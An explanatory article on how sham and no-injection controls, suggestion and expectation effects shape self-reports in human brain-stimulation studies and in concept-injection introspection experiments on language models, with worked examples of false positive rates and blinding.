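# Sham trials, suggestion and expectation effects in brain stimulation and concept injection experiments

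## What the two kinds of experiment ask, and how a false report arises

In intracranial electrical stimulation, a doctor passes a small current between electrodes in or on the brain of an awake patient, usually to map what each area does before surgery. Concept injection is a much newer technique from artificial intelligence (AI) research. A researcher adds a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the internal state of a language model while the model processes text. In both cases the experimenter asks the subject whether anything happened, then has to work out whether the intervention caused the answer.

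Patients and models sometimes report an effect when nobody has done anything to them, so experimenters mix in trials without the intervention. Sham trials for patients run exactly like real ones except that no current flows. In a no-injection trial, a model gets the same prompt and question as in a real trial, but no concept is injected.

Doctors have stimulated the brains of surgical patients for nearly 150 years, according to *Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2020). The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who founded the Montreal Neurological Institute in 1934, combined results from hundreds of patients into maps of brain function. Concept injection was first used to test self-report in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic released *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026).

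### One stimulation trial

Fox and Parvizi studied patients with epilepsy that treatment could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to monitor the patients' brain activity. In each trial, the experimenter passes an alternating current of 2 to 10 milliamps between two neighboring electrodes, at 50 cycles per second, for one or two seconds. The experimenter then asks an open question, such as "Did you notice anything?" or "Any change?", and follows up if the patient's description is unclear.

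If the patient notices nothing, the experimenter usually raises the current and tries again within a few seconds. The patient may need a minute or two to describe a complicated experience before the next trial. A session typically lasts 45 to 90 minutes and covers as many electrodes as time and the risk of seizures allow. On a sham trial, the experimenter adjusts the same settings, presses the same buttons and asks the same question.

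What patients report depends heavily on where the electrodes are. Selimbeyoglu and Parvizi (2010), in *Electrical stimulation of the human brain*, reviewed a century of such reports. Stimulation at the back of the brain made patients see flashes, colors and simple shapes. In the temporal lobe, at the side, it brought on déjà vu, fear, voices or music. Everyone in the room can see some effects, such as a hand jerking or the patient stopping mid-sentence. But nobody else can check a patient's feeling of unreality, so sham trials matter most for reports of that kind.

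### One injection trial

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. The residual stream is the list that each layer passes to the next, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) mainly studied Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers.

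A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers usually make one by comparing activations on two kinds of text. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it would have replied, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. The difference is the vector for bread. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) contrasted requests to talk about a concept with requests to talk about anything. To check the result, they added the "cat" vector, and the model brought up cats unprompted.

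The injection itself is an addition. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes it as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token, v is the steering vector, and α is the injection strength. Real lists run to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 0) for bread and (1, 1, 2) on average for other words. The steering vector is then (2, 0, −2). Now suppose that, while the model reads the experimenter's question, the residual stream at the chosen layer holds (1, 4, 2). At strength 2 the experimenter adds (4, 0, −4), and the later layers receive (5, 4, −2) instead. At strength 0 they receive (1, 4, 2), which is a no-injection trial. The intervention leaves the trained model alone, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out: its parameters stay fixed, and only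 the state passing through it changes.

In Lindsey's experiment, the model first reads a message from someone who says that he is a researcher with access to the model's internals, that he can inject "thoughts", and that he will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before that question and continues while the model writes its answer. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at many different layers, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers.

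A second language model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent and says yes before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

### Four possible outcomes

If we set aside what the subject felt or named, each trial of either kind has one of four outcomes.

| | Subject reports an effect | Subject reports nothing |
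|---|---|---|
| Current or steering vector present | Hit | Miss |
| Sham or no-injection trial | False positive | Correct denial |

The hit rate is the share of real trials that end in a hit, and the false positive rate is the share of sham or no-injection trials that end in a false positive. The hit rate has to be read alongside the false positive rate. For example, two patients might each report an effect on 40 of 100 real trials. If one never reports an effect on sham trials and the other reports one on 40 of 100, the second patient's answers give no information about whether the current was on.

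Something very close to this happened with the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Macar and colleagues found that it claimed to detect a thought on roughly 40% of injection trials. It did the same on 42.3% of trials with no injection. They therefore credit a model with detection only where its hit rate exceeds its false positive rate. (How to combine the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, d′, is a separate question.)

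Misses are harder to interpret than false positives, because current does not always produce something to notice. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites in two regions on the brain's inner surface, and patients reported an effect at little more than a third of them. In *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, Fox describes whole networks, mostly those involved in abstract thought, where stimulation rarely changes anything that patients can report. A patient who says no at such a site may be accurate. An injection can likewise be too weak to register, although Lindsey found that some concepts went unnoticed at strengths that were enough for others. A low hit rate, unlike a high false positive rate, is therefore compatible with reliable reporting.

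### How a "yes" can arise without detection

The simplest source of false reports is coincidence. People have itches, stray thoughts and twinges all day, and a patient who is waiting for an effect may attribute one to the stimulator. Fox and Parvizi think coincidence probably explains why one of their patients reported an urge to urinate after a sham trial. The closest equivalent in models is that they usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a "no" on one run and a "yes" on the next.

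The effects of an earlier trial can also carry over into a sham trial. Two patients in the same study reported smells on sham trials shortly after real stimulation had made them smell something similar, and another false positive came right after stimulation had triggered a mild seizure. These patients may have described their sensations correctly and been wrong only about when the cause occurred. Lindsey's design avoids this problem because each trial is a new conversation with no earlier injection. Running many trials within one conversation would remove that protection, since the model would process its earlier answers along with each new question.

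A false report can also arise from what the subject has been led to believe, which three overlapping terms help describe. A suggestion is an open or implied message that a certain experience is coming. An expectation effect is a change in a person's report or experience that comes from believing an intervention is taking place. Demand characteristics, a term from the psychiatrist Martin Orne, are cues that reveal to a subject what the experimenter hopes to find.

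Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues include rumors about the study, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If a test comes before and after some treatment, any student can guess that the scores should change. Orne thought that people who volunteer for research want it to succeed, and so try to be a "good subject" by working out its purpose and behaving in a way that supports it, largely without being aware of doing so. People he asked to do five push-ups as part of an experiment asked "Where?", while acquaintances he asked to do them as a favor tended to ask "Why?"

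Orne's best evidence concerned sensory deprivation, in which people cut off from sights and sounds for hours report strange effects. He and a colleague kept the trappings of such a study, including release forms and a red panic button, but removed the deprivation. Subjects sat for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. A comparison group of ten did the same without the button, and knew they were only controls. The two groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. The samples were small, and only six of the differences passed even a lenient statistical test, but the overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance. The trappings alone had produced some of the effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

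*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence that revealing a study's hypothesis changes how experienced online participants behave. According to its review of earlier work, demand effects have appeared consistently only in small, in-person student samples and where the cues were especially strong. They remain a concern in brain stimulation, where the patients are few, the experimenter is at the bedside, and a question after every pulse is a fairly strong cue.

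Expectation can produce a report even when the experimenter has no particular answer in mind. In *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning*, a study of electric current applied to a nerve in the face, 13 of the 42 people in the sham groups said they had felt the stimulation.

The prompt in Lindsey's experiment also contains cues, since it tells the model that injections happen and how often. These cues can influence even a model with no wish to please, because its training text includes many people describing their inner lives, and a question about injected thoughts invites similar descriptions. Cues can also have the opposite effect. Orne suspected that subjects who see too clearly what the experimenter wants will "lean over backwards to be honest", and Macar and colleagues suggest that training teaches some models to deny having thoughts. Either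 tendency would make a model deny injections it would otherwise have reported.

The two remaining sources are harder to deal with because the intervention itself causes them. One is a yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question. Adding a vector may make the word "yes" more likely in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models, a general shift toward yes fully explained the extra yes answers to the question about injected thoughts.

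The other is inference from one's own words. A steered model tends to write about the concept, and it can then infer the concept from what it has written. In one of Lindsey's trials, with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything. It then said that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The answer was correct, but anyone reading the transcript could have reached it. The grading therefore requires the yes to come before the concept's name. Similarly, a patient who sees their own hand jerk can report an effect without having felt one.

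No-injection trials cannot reveal either problem. Without a vector, nothing pushes the model toward yes and there is no stray amphitheater for it to notice, so the false positive rate can be zero even if every hit comes from one of these routes. Naming the right concept does not rule out these routes either. Macar and colleagues note that it is unsurprising that a model with a "bread" vector in a late layer can produce the word "bread".

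### What an experimenter can observe in each case

A patient who gives a false positive may still be accurately describing a sensation. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2022) stress that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences as well as altered reports. In *Demand characteristics and indirect suggestion effects in psychological experiments*, Lush compares this to the placebo effect and adds that people have stable differences in how far they can change their own experience to suit their goals. A patient who expects tingling may therefore feel it on a sham trial and wrongly attribute it to the stimulator. Honesty and careful questioning would not remove this error.

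With a model, the experimenter observes only the report and has no separate record of an experience to compare it with, so the experiment can test only whether the text depended on the vector, and by what route. The experimenter can also check only part of an answer. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 reported that it detected a thought, identified the thought as being about constellations, and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experimenter knows that there was an injection and which concept it carried, but has nothing to check the vividness against.

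## Running sham trials during brain mapping

A mapping session is well suited to sham trials because the examiner repeats one short routine many times, and a patient who cannot see the stimulator's settings has no obvious way to tell that a particular trial delivered no current. However, a pause or a change in the examiner's voice can reveal a sham.

### The procedure

The most careful version comes from a study of the insula, which lies folded deep in each side of the brain and handles pain, temperature and signals from the internal organs. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues, 2026) reports stimulating the insula in 50 patients at Stanford. Each patient sat upright in bed facing a camera, with no investigator in direct line of sight, so that nobody's face or posture could act as a cue.

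The examiner then chose the electrodes and the current without speaking. At random points in the session, the examiner ran a sham trial using the stimulator's built-in sham function, which delivers 0 milliamps in a trial that the patient cannot distinguish from a real one. A second observer wrote down the settings and a few keywords from the patient's answer, and the camera recorded everything.

The rest of the routine, including its timing, also has to stay the same. In the sessions that Fox and Parvizi studied, also at Stanford, trials usually came 10 to 20 seconds apart. If the examiner waited longer before a sham, or didn't ask the usual "Any change?" after it, an attentive patient could learn to tell sham trials from real ones.

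Patients cannot identify a sham trial by the absence of an effect, because real stimulation often has no effect either. In some of the studies reviewed in *Electrical stimulation of the human brain*, about half or more of the real stimulations produced no response. Patients therefore get used to answering "no", which also makes it easier for them to answer "no" on a sham trial.

### How often patients report an effect without current

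Fox and Parvizi reviewed more than a decade of mapping sessions and found 159 sham trials in 44 patients. Patients reported an effect on 11 of the trials, a false positive rate of 6.9%. Each of the 11 false reports came from a different patient, and the other 33 patients gave none.

All of the patients had recently had brain surgery and nearly all were taking painkillers, which may have made their reports less accurate. Fox and Parvizi also considered whether poor memory or a misunderstanding of the instructions might explain the errors, since severe epilepsy often impairs thinking. Among the 32 patients with IQ scores, they found no significant correlation between IQ and the false positive rate (r = 0.18). With so few patients and errors, however, they could easily have missed a modest link.

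The 11 errors came from 11 different patients, but each patient had too few sham trials to show whether any of them was especially suggestible. The average was only 3.6 trials, and the number varied widely. If every sham trial carried the same 6.9% risk of error, we would expect only one or two of the 44 patients to make two errors, so it is not surprising that none did. A patient who would give a false report on one sham trial in five would still have about a 41% chance of making no errors in four trials. The 6.9% is best treated as a rate for the group, and it is imprecise because it is based on only 11 errors.

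The content of the false reports is at least as informative as their number. Fox and Parvizi saw no elaborate or invented stories after sham trials, and no movements of the kind that expectation can sometimes produce. The errors they describe are simple, such as a smell or an urge to urinate. If a patient reports floating in space after a real pulse, we should compare that with how often patients say something similar after no pulse, and nobody in this sample did. A sample of 159 trials cannot rule out a rare case, but a complex report is harder to dismiss as a false positive than a brief tingle.

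### After-effects and the order of trials

Fox and Parvizi think that many of the 11 false positives were after-effects of real stimulation, such as the two lingering smells and the report that followed a mild seizure. They add that a less strict count could exclude such cases and the report from a patient who felt an urge to urinate. Excluding these four reports would lower the false-positive rate from 6.9% to 4.4%.

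A smell that lasts into a sham trial would also have lasted into a real one, which is a good reason to keep such reports in the sham results. If the examiner had instead stimulated through a new pair of electrodes, at a site where current does nothing, the patient would have reported the same smell and the examiner would have attributed it to the wrong site. Removing after-effects from the sham trials but not the real ones makes the real reports look more trustworthy than they are.

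To limit carry-over between trials, it makes more sense to vary the gap than to lengthen every gap, because time is limited and the surgeon needs the map. An hour has room for 240 trials at one every 15 seconds, but only 60 at one a minute. After a "no" there is little to carry over, and the next trial can follow within seconds. After a vivid effect, the examiner can ask whether it has completely gone before starting another trial. After a seizure, the examiner can also wait until the recording of the patient's brain activity has settled. The examiner can't rely on the time a patient takes to describe a complex effect, because an after-effect may last longer.

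The order of trials also matters. If sham trials came only after trials with no effect, they would contain few after-effects, and the false positive rate would be too low to apply to the whole session. The rate would be too high if they came only after strong effects. Random placement avoids both problems on average, but with three or four sham trials per patient, chance can still produce an uneven order. It therefore helps to record what happened just before each sham trial, so that an experimenter can compare those that followed an effect with those that followed nothing. A large difference in false positive rates would point to after-effects, while similar rates would point to coincidence or expectation.

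The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A patient with a lingering smell could truthfully say yes to "Did you notice anything?" and no to "Any change?", because the smell was there before the trial began. An examiner who switches between the two questions adds noise to both the hit rate and the false positive rate.

### Four tests for a report

Sham trials show how often patients in general give false reports. A surgeon or researcher usually wants to know something narrower, namely whether stimulating one particular site caused one particular experience. Lyu and colleagues faced that question 660 times, at sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus, the two regions on the brain's inner surface. Their 63 patients had come through Stanford over 18 years. The team discarded a report if it failed any of four tests:

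1. It came during a seizure or an after-discharge, which is a burst of abnormal activity that continues once the current stops.
2. It did not recur when the examiner stimulated the same site again.
3. It did not grow stronger with more current and weaker with less.
4. The patient also reported it on a sham trial.

The first test is for reports that the current caused indirectly, by triggering a seizure. A seizure can spread well beyond the electrodes, so an experience during one is weak evidence about the stimulated site.

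Repetition is the best protection against coincidence. If false reports occur at random on 6.9% of trials, an examiner who stimulates a silent site five times has about a 30% chance of hearing at least one, which would be enough to mislabel the site if a single report counted. The chance of a false report on two given trials in a row is only about one in 200. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A patient who remembers describing a warm hand, and suspects that the examiner is checking the same spot, may look for that sensation again. Repetition works better when the examiner returns to the site later, without announcing it, after trials elsewhere.

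The dose-response test has a similar weakness. Because examiners raise the current after each "no", a patient can come to expect stronger effects as the trials go on, and that expectation could make the reported effects stronger. Lyu and colleagues also required the effect to shrink when the current was lowered, which is harder for a patient to anticipate if the examiner changes the setting silently and in no fixed order.

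The fourth test can catch a false report only if there are enough sham trials. Lyu and colleagues write in one place that examiners always used sham trials to check a site, and in another that they mixed them in "when clinically feasible". A site with no sham trial nearby passes automatically. Once the team has discarded every report that also occurred on a sham trial, the remaining reports have no matching false positives, so any false positive rate has to be calculated from the data before the exclusions.

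Lyu and colleagues do give such a figure, describing reports on sham trials as very rare, "3 of 1837 trials", and consistent with Fox and Parvizi's result. If all 1,837 were sham trials, the false positive rate would be 0.16%, about a fortieth of the earlier rate. But the wording leaves it unclear whether that total also includes real trials.

The second reading, that 1,837 counts all trials, seems more likely. If all 1,837 were shams, the patients would have had about 29 each, against 3.6 in the earlier study. It would also be odd to call the false positive rate consistent with the earlier one if it had fallen fortyfold. As a total for all trials, 1,837 is just under three per site, which is plausible for a busy clinical session but low if each report needs a repetition, a change of current and a sham. The false positive rate then depends on how many of the trials were shams, and three false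 reports would match the earlier 6.9% if there were about 43 shams. The two figures should therefore not be compared directly. Even if they agreed, neither would independently confirm the other, since both come from the same hospital and some patients may appear in both.

After the exclusions, 236 of the 660 sites were still classed as responsive. At 103 of them, patients felt or noticed something in a specific part of the body. At another 84, they described what the team called complex experiences, such as floating in space, or a sense of foreboding combined with a feeling of being able to face whatever was coming. At most of the rest, patients reported dizziness, spinning or blurred focus. Ten reports were too unclear to classify.

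### Evoked moods

Moods are harder to test than tingling because they change on their own over minutes and can outlast the current. A patient in a hospital bed with electrodes in their head also has reasons to feel anxious that are unrelated to the stimulation.

In their insula study, Parvizi and colleagues accepted an emotional report only if it recurred with real stimulation, varied with the dose and never appeared on a sham trial. Reports from 11 of 342 electrode pairs, in 5 of the 50 patients, met these criteria, and most were of anxiety or nervousness. All 11 pairs were in the front half of the insula. Stimulation further back caused some patients pain, but they did not report anxiety. If anxiety were simply a reaction to the procedure, we would expect it there too, especially when the stimulation hurt.

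Those five patients averaged 13.6 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, compared with 11.7 for patients who reported nothing from the same part of the insula and 7.9 for those who reported only internal bodily sensations, which leaves some doubt about how to interpret their reports. Current might bring out anxiety more easily in people who are already prone to it. Anxious people might also be quicker to call a flutter in the chest anxiety. Sham trials cannot separate these possibilities, since in both cases the current produces a feeling that the patient has to name. They can only rule out anxiety that arises without current, and how firmly they do so depends on how many sham trials those five patients had.

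In a second example, from 2019, Kelly Bijanki and colleagues found that stimulating the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibers near the middle of the brain, cheered a woman with epilepsy and reduced her anxiety without making her drowsy. They saw the same response in two more patients. In *Probing the happy place*, a commentary on the work, Mills notes that the effect held up in all three when the team compared it with sham or off-target stimulation. Stimulating the nearby cortex did not lift the mood of a patient who responded to stimulation of the bundle.

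Off-target stimulation is a useful addition to a sham because it delivers real current. If patients cheered up because they could tell from a side effect that the stimulator was on, stimulating the neighboring site should have cheered them up too. The most striking result, from the woman's later awake brain surgery, is weaker evidence about the cause. Stimulation calmed her enough for the doctors to stop her intravenous sedatives and finish testing her, but a patient who knows that a calming stimulator is running may relax because of that knowledge.

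### What Penfield did about suggestion

Concern about suggestion is much older than the built-in sham function. Penfield became famous for his patients' reports of vivid memories during temporal lobe stimulation. One simple precaution was to stimulate without telling the patient.

Baldwin's 1952 thesis, *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man*, based on Penfield's case records and written under his guidance, gives two examples. The first is a 19-year-old whose surgeon stimulated the same point on his brain nine times. The first three times, he either noticed nothing or felt that a seizure was coming. The fourth time, he was not warned that stimulation was in progress, and after about ten seconds he said, "I feel as though I was in the bathroom at school". Later stimulations brought back a street corner in South Bend, Indiana, and music from *Guys and Dolls*. The last two produced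 nothing.

The other patient was a 45-year-old woman who heard one of her children speaking, along with noise from the neighborhood. When the surgeon repeated the stimulation without warning, she heard the noise again but not the child. Some days later she explained that she often listened for her son while he played in the street, because she worried he would have an accident.

An unannounced pulse shows that a patient can report something without a cue at that moment. Expectation could still play a part, since both patients were awake in an operating room and knew that a surgeon was testing their brains. To measure how often expectation alone produces a report, the surgeon has to announce a stimulation without delivering any current. These two cases do not confirm that Penfield did this.

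Both patients gave reports that would have failed at least one of Lyu and colleagues' four tests. The young man's memories changed from one stimulation to the next, so none was repeatable. The recording of his brain activity was abnormal during some stimulations, and he felt a seizure coming around the time he heard the music. His natural seizures also usually began while he was listening to music. The woman's report of neighborhood noise would pass the repetition test, but her report of her son's voice would not.

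Failing these tests does not mean that the patients imagined the experiences or that the current played no part in them. Stimulation might reach a large store of memories and bring up a different one each time. The historical study *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* describes a more regular pattern in Penfield's patients, whose experiences stopped as soon as the current did and returned when it resumed. Such timing is good evidence that the current causes the experiences, if the patient cannot tell when the surgeon switches it on and off.

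### Who knows which trials are real

In modern sessions the patient usually doesn't know which trials are real, but the examiner does. Fox and Parvizi's examiners had to behave "exactly as during veridical stimulation" on sham trials, which implies that they knew which trials were sham. There are practical reasons not to blind the examiner, since a clinician has to choose a safe current, raise it gradually and watch the recording for after-discharges.

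An examiner who knows whether a trial is real or sham can influence the answer without intending to. After a real pulse at a promising site, the examiner may sound more hopeful when asking "Did you notice anything?" and may follow a hesitant "no" with "Nothing at all?" After a sham, the examiner expects the same "no" and moves on. Follow-up questions can also supply content. If a patient says that something felt odd and the examiner asks "In your chest?", the examiner has suggested a location that the patient can agree with. Keeping the investigators out of sight, as Parvizi and colleagues did, removes cues from facial expressions but not from the voice.

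This kind of leak makes the sham results look better than they should. Imagine a patient who has some vague sensation on 10% of trials, whether or not there is any current, and mentions it only when pressed. If the examiner presses only after real pulses, the hit rate will be 10% and the false positive rate zero. The patient will seem perfectly honest and modestly sensitive, despite having detected nothing. A low false positive rate from an unblinded examiner is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate from a blinded one.

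The pattern of silent sites makes such a leak a less likely explanation for the results as a whole. Lyu and colleagues found responsive and silent sites within 5 millimeters of each other in the same patient, and the two kinds of site did not differ significantly in current. In the insula, silent sites typically received slightly more current than responsive ones (a median of 4 milliamps against 3), and at the front tip 81 of 93 electrodes produced nothing. A patient who only wanted to please the examiner would not know at which sites to report nothing. For leaked cues to produce this pattern, the examiner would have to expect different answers from sites a few millimeters apart. That is implausible in a first survey of a region, but more plausible when the examiner returns to a site that has already produced an interesting report.

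It would be better for one person to run the stimulator and watch the recording while another, who could see neither, asked the questions and follow-ups from a script. Parvizi and colleagues already had a second observer at the bedside, but that person was writing down the settings and so knew them too.

Researchers can also use blinding after the session. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the examiner who had delivered the stimulation interpreted each response first. At least two other people who did not know the study's hypotheses then reviewed it, and the group settled disagreements by consensus. Such reviewers have less reason to favor one kind of experience over another, but if they know that a trial was real, they may still read a mumbled "maybe" as a yes. Parvizi and colleagues went further by giving the recordings to an outside transcriber who knew neither the study's aims nor the stimulation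 settings.

Even that transcriber could not undo the effect of a leading question, because the patient had already answered it. But a blind reviewer could use the recordings to check the examiner, by counting the follow-up questions after each trial and noting how long the examiner waited for an answer. If more questions followed real trials at silent sites than followed shams, the examiner was treating the two differently.

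## Keeping people blind, and what belief does when they are not

A mapping trial lasts seconds, and the patient has few clues about whether the stimulation is real. But a session of scalp stimulation often lasts 20 minutes, and doctors may leave an implanted stimulator on for months. That gives patients time to notice that a tingle stopped early, to compare one visit with the next, or to decide that they feel better. Blinding then depends on how well the sham imitates the device's side effects, as well as on how the examiner behaves.

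### How shams imitate scalp stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a researcher passes a weak current, usually 1 or 2 milliamps, between two electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it may make them slightly more or less likely to do so. It also makes the skin tingle and itch. For a sham session, the researcher turns the current up in the normal way, leaves it on for about 30 seconds, and switches it off without telling the participant. Fassi, Hochman and colleagues (2024) report in *The importance of individual beliefs in assessing treatment efficacy* that 84% of 173 tDCS studies used a sham similar to an early version of this method.

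Sham tDCS delivers a brief current, unlike a sham trial in a mapping session, where no current flows at all. A volunteer who reports feeling something during sham tDCS is therefore often right, but would be wrong to conclude that the stimulation continued.

The method's weakness is that real stimulation can keep causing tingling after the sham current has stopped. *Intervention is a better predictor of tDCS mind-wandering effects than subjective beliefs* (Gordon, Seeto and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of 277 sessions in which people reported tingling in 89% of active sessions and 53% of shams, and itching in 81% and 42%. *The Role of Expectation and Beliefs* (Braga, Barbiani and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Greinacher and colleagues asked participants every 30 seconds whether the stimulator was on. The sham current lasted 20 seconds, and participants were confident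 that it had stopped as soon as it did. However, the frequent questions probably made them pay more attention to their skin than most volunteers would.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is harder to imitate. The operator holds a coil against the head, and each pulse produces a click and a sensation on the scalp. The simplest sham is to tilt the coil or turn it upside down. This keeps the click, but some of the magnetic field may still reach the brain. A placebo coil has a shield that weakens the field, so the operator can hold it in the correct position. Some placebo coils only click, but the most realistic ones also apply a weak electric current to the scalp to reproduce the sensation.

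Focused ultrasound, a newer method that can reach deeper parts of the brain, has similar problems. Keihani, Sanguineti and colleagues (2024), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation in Psychiatry*, list three cues that can reveal real stimulation: a sound in time with the pulses, a touch on the scalp, and warmth under the device. For a sham session, researchers can block the ultrasound with a pad or move the device away from the head, but then the participant may not hear the sound or feel the heat.

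A convincing sham can also change behavior by itself. Braga and colleagues describe work by Duecker and Sack in which sham TMS on one side of the head drew people's attention to that side and helped them detect targets there. A researcher who compared real TMS with no TMS might mistake an effect of the coil's click for an effect of the magnetic field.

One alternative is to stimulate a part of the brain that should not matter for the task, as in the off-target stimulation used to check evoked moods, so that both conditions feel much alike. However, if the results differ, either site may have produced the change, and if they don't, both sites may have had the same effect. Gordon and colleagues therefore recommend using a sham and at least one active control alongside the condition of interest.

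### Whether people can tell

O'Connell, Cossar and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking Clinical Trials of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, tested the usual sham on 100 volunteers who had never had tDCS. They told the volunteers that the study was about memory for words, to keep them from paying unusual attention to the stimulation. Each volunteer was due to come twice, at least two weeks apart, for 20 minutes of current at 2 milliamps on one visit and a 30-second sham on the other, in random order. At the end of each visit, the volunteer was asked whether they had just received real stimulation and answered yes or no.

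Most people could tell active from sham stimulation once they had felt both. On the first visit, 72% of the active group and 56% of the sham group correctly judged which they had received. On the second, the figures were 89% for active and 88% for sham. Elimination could explain part of the improvement, since the volunteers knew that the study included both conditions. But simply giving the opposite answer on the second visit would not have raised accuracy, and overall accuracy rose from 65% to 89%.

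The assessor could often tell who was receiving active stimulation too, and noticed red skin under an electrode after 59 of 98 active sessions but only 1 of 96 shams. In a trial of a treatment for pain or depression, an assessor who had seen the mark might rate the patient's improvement more generously. Headgear could hide the redness but wouldn't stop the tingling. O'Connell and colleagues suggest lowering the current to 1 milliamp, a level at which some earlier studies had found that blinding held. That may not always work, because Turi and colleagues, whose work Braga and colleagues review, found that people at 1 milliamp could guess better than chance whether the stimulation was real, even when they had felt only one of the two conditions.

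Braga and colleagues also give results for two other studies. Flanagan and colleagues tested a rapid form of TMS and found that 55% of people judged correctly after real stimulation and 74% after a sham. In a tDCS trial for depression by Brunoni and colleagues, 83% of patients in the active group guessed correctly, compared with 37% in the sham group. These figures are easier to compare if we count how many people in each group believed that they had received the real thing. (The conversion assumes that everyone chose one of the two answers.)

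| Test | Said "real" after real stimulation | Said "real" after sham |
|---|---|---|
| O’Connell and colleagues, first visit | 72% | 44% |
| O’Connell and colleagues, second visit | 89% | 12% |
| Flanagan and colleagues, TMS | 55% | 26% |
| Brunoni and colleagues, tDCS for depression | 83% | 63% |

The two columns are the hit rate and the false positive rate, and blinding holds when they are equal. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, 55% said "real" after real stimulation and only 26% did after a sham, so participants weren't just guessing, even though 55% on its own looks like chance. In the depression trial, most of the sham group believed their treatment was real, but the active group were even more likely to believe it.

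Good blinding therefore requires many people to believe falsely that the sham is real, and a false belief rate that high would be alarming in a mapping session. The second visit in O'Connell and colleagues' study has the lowest false positive rate in the table and the worst blinding. A low rate can mean that people are resisting suggestion or that the sham is a poor imitation.

A sham that delivers no current can also convince people that they are being stimulated. In *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning*, the researchers placed electrodes on the forehead and told all participants that they might or might not feel the stimulation. For the sham groups, they pretended to raise the current to a comfortable level while the stimulator made its usual sounds. Five of 21 sham participants in the first experiment and 8 of 21 in the second reported feeling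 a current. In the second experiment, 7 sham participants also reported discomfort, more than in either group that received current.

Sham participants who reported feeling the stimulation may also have performed differently from those who didn't. The task was to learn to reach accurately while the view of the movement was rotated by 30 degrees. In the second experiment, sham participants who had "felt" the stimulation seemed to adapt faster at first than those who hadn't. In the first experiment, both subgroups started at a similar pace, and those who had felt nothing fell behind later. With subgroups as small as 5 and 8 people, the researchers did not test these differences statistically. More alert people may also have both learned faster and noticed more sensations on their foreheads.

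### Believed treatment and actual treatment

People may recognize a sham treatment without this changing the results. To investigate whether it does, Fassi and colleagues reanalyzed four studies with 387 participants in total. In each, they compared how well outcomes matched the treatment people had received with how well outcomes matched the treatment people thought they had received.

The clearest result came from 121 patients with depression who were assigned to real or sham TMS. By week six, patients who believed their treatment was real had improved by almost 7 points more on a standard depression scale than those who believed it was a sham. Adding the actual treatment to an analysis that already included belief did not improve the analysis. In a study of tDCS and mind-wandering in 150 healthy people, belief was again a better predictor than actual treatment. In a third study, of 64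 adults who used tDCS at home for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), believing the treatment was real was associated with a drop of 3.3 points in inattention symptoms, and actually receiving it with a drop of 4.2.

These results are hard to read as effects of belief, because all three studies asked people only at the end what they thought they had received. A patient who has recovered from depression has a good reason to guess that the treatment was real, so belief can predict recovery without having caused it. In a trial where neither the treatment nor belief has any effect, 50 of 100 patients might still get better on their own. If 40 of those 50 guess "real", along with 15 of the 50 who did not improve, then 73% of the patients who guessed "real" will have improved, compared with 22% of those who guessed "sham".

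Fassi and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to their remaining study as better evidence. In it, 52 older patients with depression guessed their treatment after the first week of TMS, before their symptoms had clearly changed. Belief and actual treatment interacted, and the patients who improved most had received real stimulation but thought it was a sham. If hope were causing the improvement, we would expect patients who thought their stimulation was real to improve most. Fassi and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that an early guess may reflect what patients expect more than any benefit they have felt. With 52 patients divided into four groups, the pattern could also be due to chance.

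Gordon and colleagues object to the mind-wandering result in particular. They come from the laboratory that ran the original experiment and were answering an earlier analysis of it by Fassi and Cohen Kadosh. The experiment had a sham group and four active groups of 30 people each, but only the group that received 2 milliamps showed a convincing increase in mind-wandering. They argue that combining all the groups mixes one dose that worked with three that did not, which makes actual treatment look less important.

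They therefore compared the 2-milliamp group with the sham group alone. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was 7.4 for actual treatment and 0.28 for belief. In this comparison, then, the evidence was for an effect of the current and against an effect of belief.

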